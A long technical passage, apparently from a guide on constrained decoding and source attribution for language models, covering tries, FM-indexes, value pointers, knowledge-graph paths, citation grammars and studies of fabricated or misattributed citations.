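In the running example, a builder could likewise attach a region, a year and a unit to every figure and require a growth formula to compare two years of the same region. The decoder would then block (46 − 10) / 10, which mixes two regions. It would still allow (46 − 40) / 40, which gives 15% for Europe without the UK, (14 − 10) / 10, which gives 40% for the UK, and (60 − 50) / 50, which gives 20% for the two together. Which of these answers the user's question depends on what the user meant by Europe.

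## Copying values and quotations from the source

A schema that accepts any number as revenue will accept numbers that don't appear in the sales table, such as 47 and 64. A builder can exclude such figures by making the system copy every value and quotation from the source. In one approach, the decoder lets the model write only strings that occur in the source. In the other, the model outputs a location in the source, and ordinary code inserts the text or number from that location.

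### Decoding along a trie

A trie is a tree of allowed strings in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. If each digit is one token, the four figures in the sales table form this trie:

```
start ─┬─ 1 ─┬─ 0 ─ end
       │     └─ 4 ─ end
       └─ 4 ─┬─ 0 ─ end
             └─ 6 ─ end
```

At the start, the decoder masks every token except 1 and 4, so the model cannot write 64. After 4, it allows only 0 and 6, which excludes 47. After the second digit, the value has to end. If the table also contained the value 4, the model could stop after the 4.

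The model still chooses which branch of the trie to follow, and sometimes every branch leads to a wrong answer. If asked for total European revenue in 2024, a model might correctly add 40 and 10 and give most of its probability to the digit 5. No figure in the table starts with 5, so the mask forces the model to report one of the four cells. The builder can add "not in the table" to the trie as a fifth string, which allows the model to abstain but doesn't guarantee that it will.

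A trie of complete records rules out more errors. If its strings have the form "UK, 2025: 14", a model that has written "UK, 2025:" can only finish with 14. The value therefore always matches its label, although the model may have picked the wrong label for the question.

Real tokens often cover several characters, so a trie needs the same alignment work as a grammar. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) give the example of the labels `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. The token "medical" crosses seven characters of the trie, and the next token may be "_bill", "_cod" or "_rec". Their program works out in advance which tokens fit at each point of the trie, so finding the allowed tokens takes less than a microsecond per step, whether the set has ten strings or 10,000. They prove that the output is identical to that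 of a general engine given the same list, so a trie distorts the odds among valid strings just as any other mask does.

Xu and Bouyarmane tested six models on four classification tasks with between 42 and 150 labels, such as sorting messages from bank customers by intent. Every constrained output was a valid label, and a constrained method was the most accurate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task. On the banking task, the trie raised the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 6.6% valid labels to 100%, and from 4.8% correct answers to 24.8%. About three-quarters of its answers with the trie were therefore valid labels for the wrong intent.

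The constraint can also lower accuracy. On the task with 150 labels, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.0% under the constraint when it answered without reasoning first. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because the researchers matched each unconstrained answer to a similar label afterwards, whereas a mask commits the model to a label from the first token. In the largest test, the model had to choose among the 74,719 diagnosis codes used in American medicine. Every constrained output was an existing code, but none was correct, and the unconstrained method also scored zero.

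### Indexing every substring

A quotation can start at any word of a document, and a trie would have to store the text again from each possible starting point. Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Search Engines*, used an FM-index instead, which is a compressed index of every substring in a collection of texts. To build one, a program adds an end marker to the text, writes out all its rotations and sorts them. For the text CABAC, with # as the end marker, the sorted rotations are:

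```
#CABAC
ABAC#C
AC#CAB
BAC#CA
C#CABA
CABAC#
```

Sorting puts all occurrences of a string in neighbouring rows. The two rows that begin with A, for example, represent the two places where A occurs in the text. The last column gives the symbol before each occurrence, here C and B. The index keeps only the first and last columns, and a search extends a string backwards one symbol at a time, narrowing the range of rows. If the program indexes the text in reverse, the last column gives the symbol after each occurrence instead, so the decoder can look up which tokens may come next. In an example from Bevilacqua and colleagues, the only words that can follow "carbon" are "tax", "dioxide" and "atom".

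In one search engine built this way, the model generated short strings that a relevant passage was likely to contain, and the index located the passages. This is a form of generative retrieval, in which a model finds documents by writing text that identifies them. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) applies similar constraints to recommendation, using a trie to prevent the model from producing identifiers for items that don't exist or are too old to recommend.

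*From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) describes RICHES, a system that combines search with answering by alternating between free text and evidence that the decoder restricts to strings in an FM-index. When asked who in the Bible had a baby at 100, RICHES wrote a keyword and retrieved the statement that Sarah was 90 when Isaac was born, then retrieved the statement that Abraham was 100. Both statements matched the index exactly, but the free text that followed gave the answer as "Sarah and Abraham".

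Text that exactly matches the index may still differ from the original source. RICHES worked best with short, self-contained statements that another model had written from Wikipedia passages, replacing "he", for example, with the person's name. With these statements, its first piece of evidence was right for 33.9% of questions, compared with 20.6% when the index held Wikipedia's own sentences. But if the other model put in the wrong name, the decoder would copy the error. A builder who promises verbatim quotations therefore has to index the original text.

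The constraint also makes a bad start harder to recover from, because the first words generated may lead only to irrelevant passages. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs in play. Keeping ten instead of one raised the score for correct answers from 19.3 to 40.2 out of 100. They also examined 50 failures on questions that required combining facts. In 52% of them, the index contained the right statement but the model did not generate it. In another 40%, the statement was missing or did not make sense on its own.

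### Pointers that ordinary code resolves

With a pointer, the model doesn't write the value at all. In the running example, it could write:

`UK revenue in 2025 was {{sales.UK.2025}} million.`

A program splits the pointer into a table, a row and a column. It checks that the table `sales` exists and has a row called `UK` and a column called `2025`. If all three exist, it reads the cell and replaces the pointer with 14. The pointer `{{sales.Asia.2025}}` fails because the table has no row for Asia, so the program should withhold the sentence or show a gap. If it had the model generate a number instead, that number would not be guaranteed to come from the table.

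The pointer `{{sales.UK.2024}}` passes all three checks, but the resulting sentence, "UK revenue in 2025 was 10 million," reports the 2024 figure as the 2025 one. A trie of valid addresses would have prevented the pointer to Asia but would still allow this one.

Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, uses pointers for quotations and calls the method deterministic quoting. It divides documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference. The model writes the reference along with its own copy of the passage. The program discards the copy, looks up the reference and displays the stored passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

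In a test with 60 questions, Invetech found no altered text in the blue boxes. The surrounding prose contained hallucinations in 2% of cases, compared with 12% for an ordinary retrieval system. That is a difference of only about six cases, and the company has not published the data. The quoted material was relevant in 92% of cases, so it was irrelevant in about five, even though any quotation shown was word for word.

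Alternatively, the model can copy a passage and a program can then search for it in the source. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarising several documents that looks first for an exact match. If it finds none, it accepts the most similar stretch of text, provided the similarity is above a threshold. Approximate matching tolerates small copying differences, but it can let through a quotation with a changed word. The system should therefore display the source text rather than the model's copy.

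Ordinary prose can also contain pointers to single values. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a model receives structured data and writes a text with pointers to fields in the data. If the program can't resolve a pointer, "undefined" appears in its place. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the method to write reports on basketball games from match statistics. Three of the researchers checked the pointers and judged that more than 99.5% led to the intended field for both models.

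They compared this with a program that searched finished reports for values from the data and guessed which fields they came from. The program guessed correctly only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because the same small numbers appear many times in a table of basketball statistics. This is a good reason to have the model write pointers as it composes the text instead of reconstructing them later.

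Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether pointers help readers find errors. They planted mistakes by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by no more than two, so that a report might give a player 12 points instead of 13. Sixty people then judged whether reports were correct. For some reports, they could hover over a number to see where it came from. When they could, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors. Showing readers the source of each number therefore does not replace a check that the model chose the right cell.

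### Matching rules for numbers the model writes

A pointer inserts a value exactly as the source stores it, so Philippine growth in 2024 would appear as 5.69201612823412%. Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, lets the model write a more readable version and compares it with the record the model cites. The builder can choose among four rules for this comparison.

| Rule | When the written number passes | Example |
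|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | 46 for a stored 46 |
| Rounded | Both numbers are equal after rounding to a set number of decimals | 5.7 for 5.692, with one decimal |
| Scaled | It equals the stored value after multiplication by a permitted factor | 46 for 46,000,000, with a factor of one million |
| Tolerance | It lies within a set distance of the stored value, and the text says "about" or similar | "about 45" for 46, with a tolerance of 1 |

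Solatorio proves that every number marked as verified matches some record under the chosen rules, and that tightening the rules can only remove marks. Both proofs hold however loose the rules are, so how much a mark guarantees depends on the details of each rule.

The rounding rule, for example, rounds both numbers before comparing them. When rounding to whole numbers, it accepts 6.4% for a stored 5.692% because both become 6. A builder can prevent this by rounding only the stored value and requiring the written number to equal the result, which would accept 6% and reject 6.4%. The scaling rule accepts a number if any permitted factor makes it match the stored value, even if the sentence gives a different factor. If one million is a permitted factor, a marked 46 followed by "thousand" would be accepted for a stored 46,000,000. To prevent this, the program has to read the unit together with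 the number.

The protocol can verify a number only if the model attaches an identifier to it. Solatorio mentions that models did this reasonably often in early experiments, but gives no rate. The protocol does not yet cover figures calculated from several records, such as a growth rate.

### Paths in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them. Triples can form a path, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Bob is the father of Charlie". *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) restricts a model to paths that exist in the graph. The method collects all paths of up to two steps from the entities in the question, writes them out as text and builds a trie from them. A small model trained for the task generates ten paths along this trie and, after each one, proposes an answer without the constraint.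 A larger general model then reads the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer, also without a constraint.

Luo and colleagues report "zero reasoning hallucination", which they define as every generated path being present in the graph. The constraint guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. The final answers included a correct one for 92.6% of questions on one benchmark and 75.8% on a harder one. On the harder benchmark, the constraint improved the evidence shown to the reader much more than it improved the answers. When the researchers removed it, the share of correct answers barely changed, but only 48.1% of them came with a path that existed in the graph. In one case, the unconstrained model correctly answered that JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, Alabama, after writing that he was born in Tampa.

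A path can also exist without implying the answer. In one of the paper's successful examples, the question is who Niall Ferguson's wife is. The generated path leads from Ferguson to his child Thomas and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but two people can have a child without being married. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of the field, treats a path's presence in the graph and its fit with the question as separate requirements. A program could require the relation "spouse", but something would first have to translate "wife" into that relation.

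*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) uses a finer-grained version that constrains one triple at a time and lifts the constraint between triples. This lets the model reason in ordinary language there, but the guarantee covers only the triples, not that reasoning.

Most knowledge graphs are incomplete. Suppose the company stores its sales data in a graph that doesn't list the UK as part of Europe. A user asks which part of Europe had the lowest revenue in 2025. The right answer is the UK, with 14 million, but the only path from Europe leads to "Europe without the UK", with 46 million. The decoder returns this valid path, and nothing in it shows that a region is missing. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) states formally that if a constraint excludes every correct answer, the probability of a correct output is zero, however good the model. In the system by Luo and colleagues, the general model could still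 answer correctly from memory, but the graph would not support that answer.

Models often answer despite such gaps. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) gave models facts from a graph after deleting one of them. On two benchmarks, this left no path to an answer in 41% and 44% of cases. In those cases, seven openly available models still gave an answer between 17.4% and 50.6% of the time on the first benchmark and between 2.0% and 25.9% on the second. These models were given the facts in their prompt and could decline to answer. A model that must follow a trie can decline only if the builder has included that option, which a program can trigger by checking whether any suitable path exists.

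A missing path in a knowledge graph doesn't show that a fact is false (*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, 2026). *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) therefore uses checks with three outcomes: true, false and unknown. It rejects a candidate answer only if the graph contradicts it, which works as long as the facts in the graph are correct. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) instead prompts the model to infer a missing relation from other paths. This may recover correct answers, but the graph is no longer guaranteed to contain the stated fact.

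*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines filling gaps from Wikipedia and measures separately whether an added fact is correct and whether the cited passage implies it. The second measure is the relevant one for faithfulness.

### Errors that survive exact copying

In the sentence "UK revenue in 2025 was 10 million", the number comes from the wrong cell of the table. A program can prevent this error by generating "UK revenue in 2025" from the row and column in the pointer, or catch it by comparing the region and year in the sentence with those in the pointer. Neither method helps if the user asked about Europe and the model wrote a sentence about the UK that matches the pointer.

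The program should copy units and dates along with the values. In the sales table, the word "millions" appears only in the header, so a program that copies only the cell loses it. The index should store the unit and period with each value, and the program should insert all three together. It can then reject a sentence in which the model adds a conflicting unit or year.

Quotations can lose a qualifier. Suppose the company's annual report also states that "UK revenue will reach 16 million in 2026 if the new warehouse opens on time." An FM-index allows the model to quote the first eight words and stop, which makes a conditional forecast look unconditional. A program can prevent this by requiring quotations to consist of complete sentences, but it would still miss a condition in the next sentence or in a footnote. Rules for shortening quotations need particular care. *Verifiable by Construction*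 (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests medical question answering, accepts quotations with an ellipsis in the middle as verbatim. A rule of this kind can let a quotation lose the word "not".

Selective quotation is harder to detect because each quotation may be complete and accurate. A clinical guideline might recommend a drug in one paragraph and exclude pregnant patients in another, and a system that quotes only the first would mislead a doctor. If the source has a separate field for exclusions, a program can always display the exclusions with the recommendation. In ordinary text, someone has to judge which passages belong together.

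Judging which text is relevant is difficult even for specialists. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, describe a system that searches research papers and returns only verbatim passages, which they call "hallucination-free question answering". They asked researchers in the field to mark the most relevant text in 100 combinations of a query and an excerpt. The annotators kept a single sentence from one excerpt of 4,700 characters and three-quarters of the text in another. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous words. The paper describes the annotation as subjective, so some of the differences between the model's selections and the annotators' may be reasonable. But a system that copies perfectly can still omit what a reader needs.

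Finally, the model can add unsupported prose around a correct value. "UK revenue rose to 14 million thanks to the new warehouse" contains the right figure and an invented cause. A program can prevent such additions by allowing only fixed templates, such as "[region] revenue in [year] was [value] million". Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that careful templates can strictly rule out hallucinations, but take a lot of manual work and may sound robotic. If the model writes freely instead, checking the added words requires judging what they mean.

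This gap was large in the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, who gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and asked them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. A program checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the wording check, a problem that pointers would solve. Claude Opus 5 attached verified quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of claims. The highest share of fully supported claims for any model was 78.3%.

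For most of the remaining claims by Claude Opus 5, the quotations supported only part of the sentence. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for more quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model quoting too little of the evidence it had. An automatic search for more quotations can fix this, but it relies on a judge that can be wrong.

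## Requiring a citation for every claim

A model can answer in its own words, rather than copying its source, and cite a supporting passage for each claim. The answer can then summarise or combine passages, and a reader can still look up the evidence. Decoding rules can ensure that every sentence has a citation and that every citation points to a supplied passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence or that the model used the passage to write it.

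### From document to reference

Suppose a user asks how much UK revenue grew in 2025 and why. Before any question arrives, a program splits the company's annual report into chunks, which are passages short enough to cite. It gives each chunk an identifier and records where it starts and ends. When the user asks, a search component selects the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input:

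| Identifier | Passage |
|---|---|
| P1 | "Organic growth in Europe was 9%." |
| P2 | "UK revenue will reach 16 million in 2026 if the new warehouse opens on time." |
| P3 | "UK revenue was 14 million in 2025, after 10 million in 2024." |

The model outputs: "UK revenue grew by 4 million in 2025 (P3). The new warehouse lifted sales (P2)." A program then turns each identifier into a link. *citation flow* describes an open-source project in which an identifier such as "paper::s13" names a document and a sentence. The program uses it to look up the positions of the sentence's first and last characters. When a reader clicks the citation, the page scrolls to a card with the full passage.

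The size of the chunks affects how useful a citation is. If each chunk is a whole page, the reader has to search it for the evidence. Single-sentence chunks make citations precise, but a sentence may contain a "this" or an "it" that makes no sense alone. The model also can't cite a passage that the search misses, even if that passage is where the report explains the growth.

To prevent citations to nonexistent passages, a builder can put the passage identifiers in a trie. If the identifiers are P1, P2 and P3, then once the model has written "(P", the decoder allows only 1, 2 or 3. This guarantees citation validity as long as the program keeps each identifier with its passage. It does not guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim, as an example in citeformer's *Getting started* illustrates. The prompt asks for a paragraph about language models and supplies three sources, including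 Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". The model cannot cite a fourth source, but it could cite the poem for a claim about language models.

The warehouse sentence in the sample answer has the same problem. P2 exists, but it is a forecast for 2026 and gives no reason for the growth in 2025.

### A grammar that requires citations

A constraint on identifiers takes effect only when the model starts a citation, so an answer with no citations at all satisfies it. To make citations compulsory, the builder needs a grammar for the whole answer:

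```
answer     = one or more sentences
sentence   = text " (" identifier ")."
identifier = "P1" | "P2" | "P3"
text       = any characters except brackets and full stops
```

The decoder now blocks the full stop until the model has written an identifier, so every sentence in a completed answer has a valid citation.

The rule for `text` excludes full stops, so the model cannot write "4.5 million" or "Inc." Allowing them would let the model write two sentences before a citation. Even with full stops excluded, one sentence can contain several claims, as in "UK revenue grew by 4 million and the new warehouse lifted sales (P3)." The grammar requires one citation per sentence, and a program can't divide a sentence into claims without interpreting it.

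A small model may also keep writing text and never reach the citation. By default, citeformer's strictest policy therefore limits the text of each sentence to 240 characters. When the model reaches the limit, the grammar forces a citation, even in the middle of a clause. The builder can raise or remove the limit.

A stricter grammar can require quoted evidence as well as a document identifier. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes FullCite, in which a finite automaton tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the decoder allows only text from the source document. Models that were only prompted to cite in this format named the right document but left out the quotation in about 13% of cases on a set of biomedical questions. This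 never happened with the automaton.

### What a citation interface provides

A builder who uses a commercial service may not be able to add a grammar for citations. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of Claude models that handles chunking and references itself. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, or accepts chunks prepared by the builder. The model marks its citations in an internal format, which the service converts into character positions for plain text, page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for prepared chunks. The service also returns the cited passage without charging for it as model output.

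The documentation doesn't explicitly guarantee that every location is valid, but the method makes invented passages unlikely. citeformer's documentation makes the stronger claim that an invented index is "a provider-side impossibility". For plain text, a builder can easily check a location by extracting the text at the returned positions and comparing it with the returned passage. For a PDF, the program has to search the cited pages for the passage.

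Anthropic's API does not guarantee that a citation is present. It rejects requests that combine citations with a schema, so Anthropic recommends that developers who want a source for each field ask for one line per field and parse the lines themselves. In its example, the model is given the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and returns values for `grass_color` and `sky_color`, each with a citation to the right sentence. Anthropic then tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either." The API also accepts a prompt that asks for only JSON, but the response may contain few or no citations.

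The builder's own code can close this gap, whatever the model does, by rejecting any record with an uncited field. If the fields hold copied values, the code can also require each value to appear in the cited passage. This check would catch a revenue of 15 with a citation to P3, but not a revenue of 10, because P3 also contains the 2024 figure, which is 10.

Anything the model needs to cite has to be in the document itself. The interface has separate fields for a document's title and for background information, and the model can read both but cite neither. If a builder writes "all figures in millions" in the background field, the model can use the right unit, but no citation can show the reader where the unit came from.

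### Links the model writes itself

A model can write a web address or bibliographic reference that looks right but doesn't exist. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models without a search tool to write short academic paragraphs with references. They looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases. The highest share confirmed for any combination of model and prompt was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet. Many of the unconfirmed references were ambiguous, and a manual check of 35 of these found that 16 were fabricated and four were real.

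When the prompt restricted the publication years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that Zhao and colleagues could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, though only 1.5% of its references had a year outside the permitted range. The model could follow the date rule without knowing any suitable papers. The study tested older models working from memory, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems with search.

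Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten commercial systems, most of which could search the web. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified pages with an archived copy as having gone offline, and links without one as hallucinated, meaning that the page had apparently never existed. Between 3% and 13% of all links were classified as hallucinated, with the lowest rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search and the highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent.

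The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed without being archived, but the difference between the two kinds of dead link can still help diagnose the cause. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had an archived copy, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an outdated index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had one, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that those models wrote addresses without drawing on search results.

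They also gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The models could test their links and replace the bad ones before finishing.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links and 0.5% of Gemini's were hallucinated. It defines hallucinated links as a subset of dead ones, so these shares cannot be larger than those in the table. The checker also could not classify between 10% and 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were live.

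The improvement also depends on the model acting on the results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were bad. A builder can avoid this dependence by having a program test the links after the model finishes and remove those that fail. Every link the reader sees will then have opened when it was checked, although the page may still be irrelevant.

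A model that can only choose links from a list of search results cannot invent an address. Commercial assistants do not disclose exactly how they produce their links, but *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many came from their search results, using chat histories donated by 613 people. About 95% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited were among the results, as were 99.6% of Grok's and all 7,610 of DeepSeek's. Among the models behind ChatGPT, the rate ranged from 87.5% to 100%. A link from outside the results may still be real, since the model could have remembered it. A rate of 100% in the logs is consistent with an enforced rule but does not prove that there is one.

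### How often the cited passage supports the claim

Citations are valid much more often than they support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to 14 models that could search the web and write reports with links. One program extracted each claim and its link, and another fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table lists five of the models.

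| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links work and are on topic, but fewer than half support the claim they are cited for. That share also fell as the agents searched more.

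The test probably understates how often sources support the claims that cite them. If several sentences come before a single link, the program assigns the link to all of them, although it may belong only to the last. When uncertain, the judge also counts a claim as unsupported. But the differences between models are too large for the test's strictness to explain all the failures. Onweller and colleagues, at the consultancy PwC, calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Newer models have since replaced those in the table and may do better.

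Yeginbergen and colleagues supplied the documents themselves, which removes the effects of web search. They compared the models' citations with reference answers and scored them out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous citations. With the automaton in force, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Questions | Right document | Right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 74.6 | 55.1 |
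| Questions from 32 fields (ExpertQA) | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 43.4 | 17.4 |

Every completed citation had the required form, but the model found the right document much more often than the right passage. A low passage score does not always mean that the citation lacks support, because another sentence in the document may support the claim equally well. In addition, a language model selected the reference passages for two of the three sets. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents, so the ranking of search results is likely to influence what the model cites.

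A system can check whether its sources support an answer before showing it. In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a model first drafts an answer with citations. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares each statement with its cited passages, and the system discards statements that fail. The first model then answers the question again from one passage at a time. If the second model accepts a statement from one of these answers, a program adds the passage's number to it. The number records which passage the first model was given, but the statement may have come from that model's memory instead.

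Finally, the model combines the accepted statements into a fluent answer. Qian and colleagues report better citations across five models and four sets of questions, but their method doesn't check the answer after this last step. The prompt tells the model to preserve the meaning, but the model can still merge two statements and attach the wrong number. Running the support check on the final wording would catch some of these errors, depending on how accurate the checking model is.

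### Citations added after the answer

Researchers call it post-rationalisation when a model answers first and then finds a passage to cite, as in the example of Germany's capital. Some systems do this by design. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares models that cite as they write with models that answer first and then insert citations into the finished text. But even a model that cites as it writes usually places the citation at the end of the sentence, after the claim is complete.

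Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, in which the citation for Heath Ledger moved to a Batman television episode, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the group with the most characters. It adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The passage that the model did cite stays in the input.
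3. The same model answers again with the same prompt. The program finds the sentence most similar to the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. On RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers, it moved for 25 of 864, or 2.9%. The results can't show which of those differences accounts for the lower rate.

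A test of this kind needs a control, because a model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. In the main version, removing those words restores the original input exactly. The model always picks its most probable token, so it then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. This shows that the planted words caused the citations to move. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, moved their citations at similar rates on Natural Questions, between 12.8% and 14.7%. Rewarding correct answers evidently does little to make a model cite the passage it used.

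Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported rates of up to 57% on Natural Questions. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 7 billion |
| Citations per statement | One or more | Exactly one |
| Answers counted | Those that repeat the planted words | All in the required format |
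| Control without planted words | No | Yes |
| Moves to a retrieved but uncited passage | 57% | 14.0% |
| Moves to a passage cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| Moves to an unrelated passage | 12% | 10.8% |

The choice of which answers to count explains only part of the gap. The planted words reappeared in 63% to 70% of Command R+'s answers. If Wallat and colleagues had also counted the other answers, and none of those had cited the altered passage, the 57% would have fallen to between 36% and 40%. The number of citations per statement may matter more. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen had to replace its original citation with it. The rates for unrelated passages are almost the same, so the studies differ mostly in how the models treat passages on the right topic.

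A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source depends partly on matching words. That is a serious defect, since the original passage was still there and still supported the claim. It does not show that the model answered from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the original passage and then cited the altered one for its matching words. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model told to answer only from the passages could also be following its instructions when it cites the altered passage, which now contains words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this was the case.

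A citation that stays in place isn't evidence of reliance either, because the original passage may match the wording of the claim better than the altered one does. Wallat and colleagues present stability under irrelevant additions as necessary but not sufficient for reliance. Other tests edit the evidence itself and check whether the answer changes.

Experiments on a model's internal computation also suggest that matching plays a large part. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B on each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones turned the citation on or off. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough, even though the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer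 itself were not among the most decisive.

This suggests that the model decides whether to cite a document largely by recognising that the document and the question name the same entity. The study covers one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how the model arrived at its answers, so it can't establish whether the document contributed to a given answer.

### Inserting a fact together with its citation

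*Guidance*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds citations without a separate step for choosing them. A program first converts the documents into a pool of facts and splits each fact into a prefix and a tail. From P3, it might store the prefix "UK revenue in 2025 was" and the tail "14 million". During decoding, the method looks ahead at the model's upcoming text. If it matches a prefix, the method replaces the model's continuation with the stored tail and adds the citation. A model that was about to write "15 million" would produce "14 million" with a citation to P3.

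The inserted words come from the fact pool regardless of what the model has memorized, so the system relies on its source for those words. But the program that builds the pool may misread a passage, or the method may match the wrong prefix. For example, if the model is about to report the UK's organic growth and the closest prefix is about growth in Europe, the method could insert management's 9% and cite P1. The model itself writes any text that matches no prefix, so the method does not guarantee a citation for every sentence.

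The paper reports that the method improves on the best earlier systems by 11.2% on LongBench-Cite, which measures how well citations support answers about long documents. According to *SelfCite* (2025), a language model judges how fully the cited sentences support each statement and whether each citation contributes support, and the test combines the two judgments into a single score.

### When no passage fits

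In the running example, none of the three passages explains why UK revenue grew, but a grammar that requires a citation in every sentence forces the model to choose one. Suppose the model has written "The new warehouse lifted sales" and assigns a probability of 0.96 to ending the sentence without a citation, 0.03 to citing P2 and 0.01 to citing another passage. The mask removes the uncited ending, which raises the probability of citing P2 to 0.75. If the model then cites P2, the reader sees a reference to the annual report on a claim that the model would almost certainly have left uncited.

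According to citeformer's documentation, a model under the strictest policy has to cite the retrieved passages even when they are irrelevant. The library also has a policy that requires citations only for quotations and one that lets the model decide when to cite. After generation, it can use a separate model to flag sentences that their sources do not support. Builders can get a further warning by logging how much probability the mask removes from ending a sentence without a citation.

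*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested what models do when they must cite a source but have no suitable one. Each assignment called for a section of about 600 words on earlier research, covering six subtopics with at least one citation for each. The models were given four real papers, and the last two subtopics were traps that none of these papers dealt with. Two models wrote a total of 90 drafts for three such assignments, under two sets of instructions.

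Under the open instructions, the model could draw on any literature it knew. Under the restricted instructions, it was told to cite only the four papers, not to invent references, and to insert a placeholder for any subtopic that lacked evidence. A program checked each reference against the records of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, so no language model judged the results.

| Model | Instructions | Fabricated citations | Traps marked with a placeholder |
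|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Open | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Restricted | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Open | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Restricted | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

With open instructions, GPT-4o mini wrote confident text about the traps without the required citations. GPT-5.2 provided citations but fabricated a quarter of them. In seven cases the identifier did not exist, and in 27 it belonged to a paper with a different author or year. The more capable model fabricated more because it followed the instructions more closely. It also cited 41 real papers from outside the supplied set, some of which may have been good sources for the traps.

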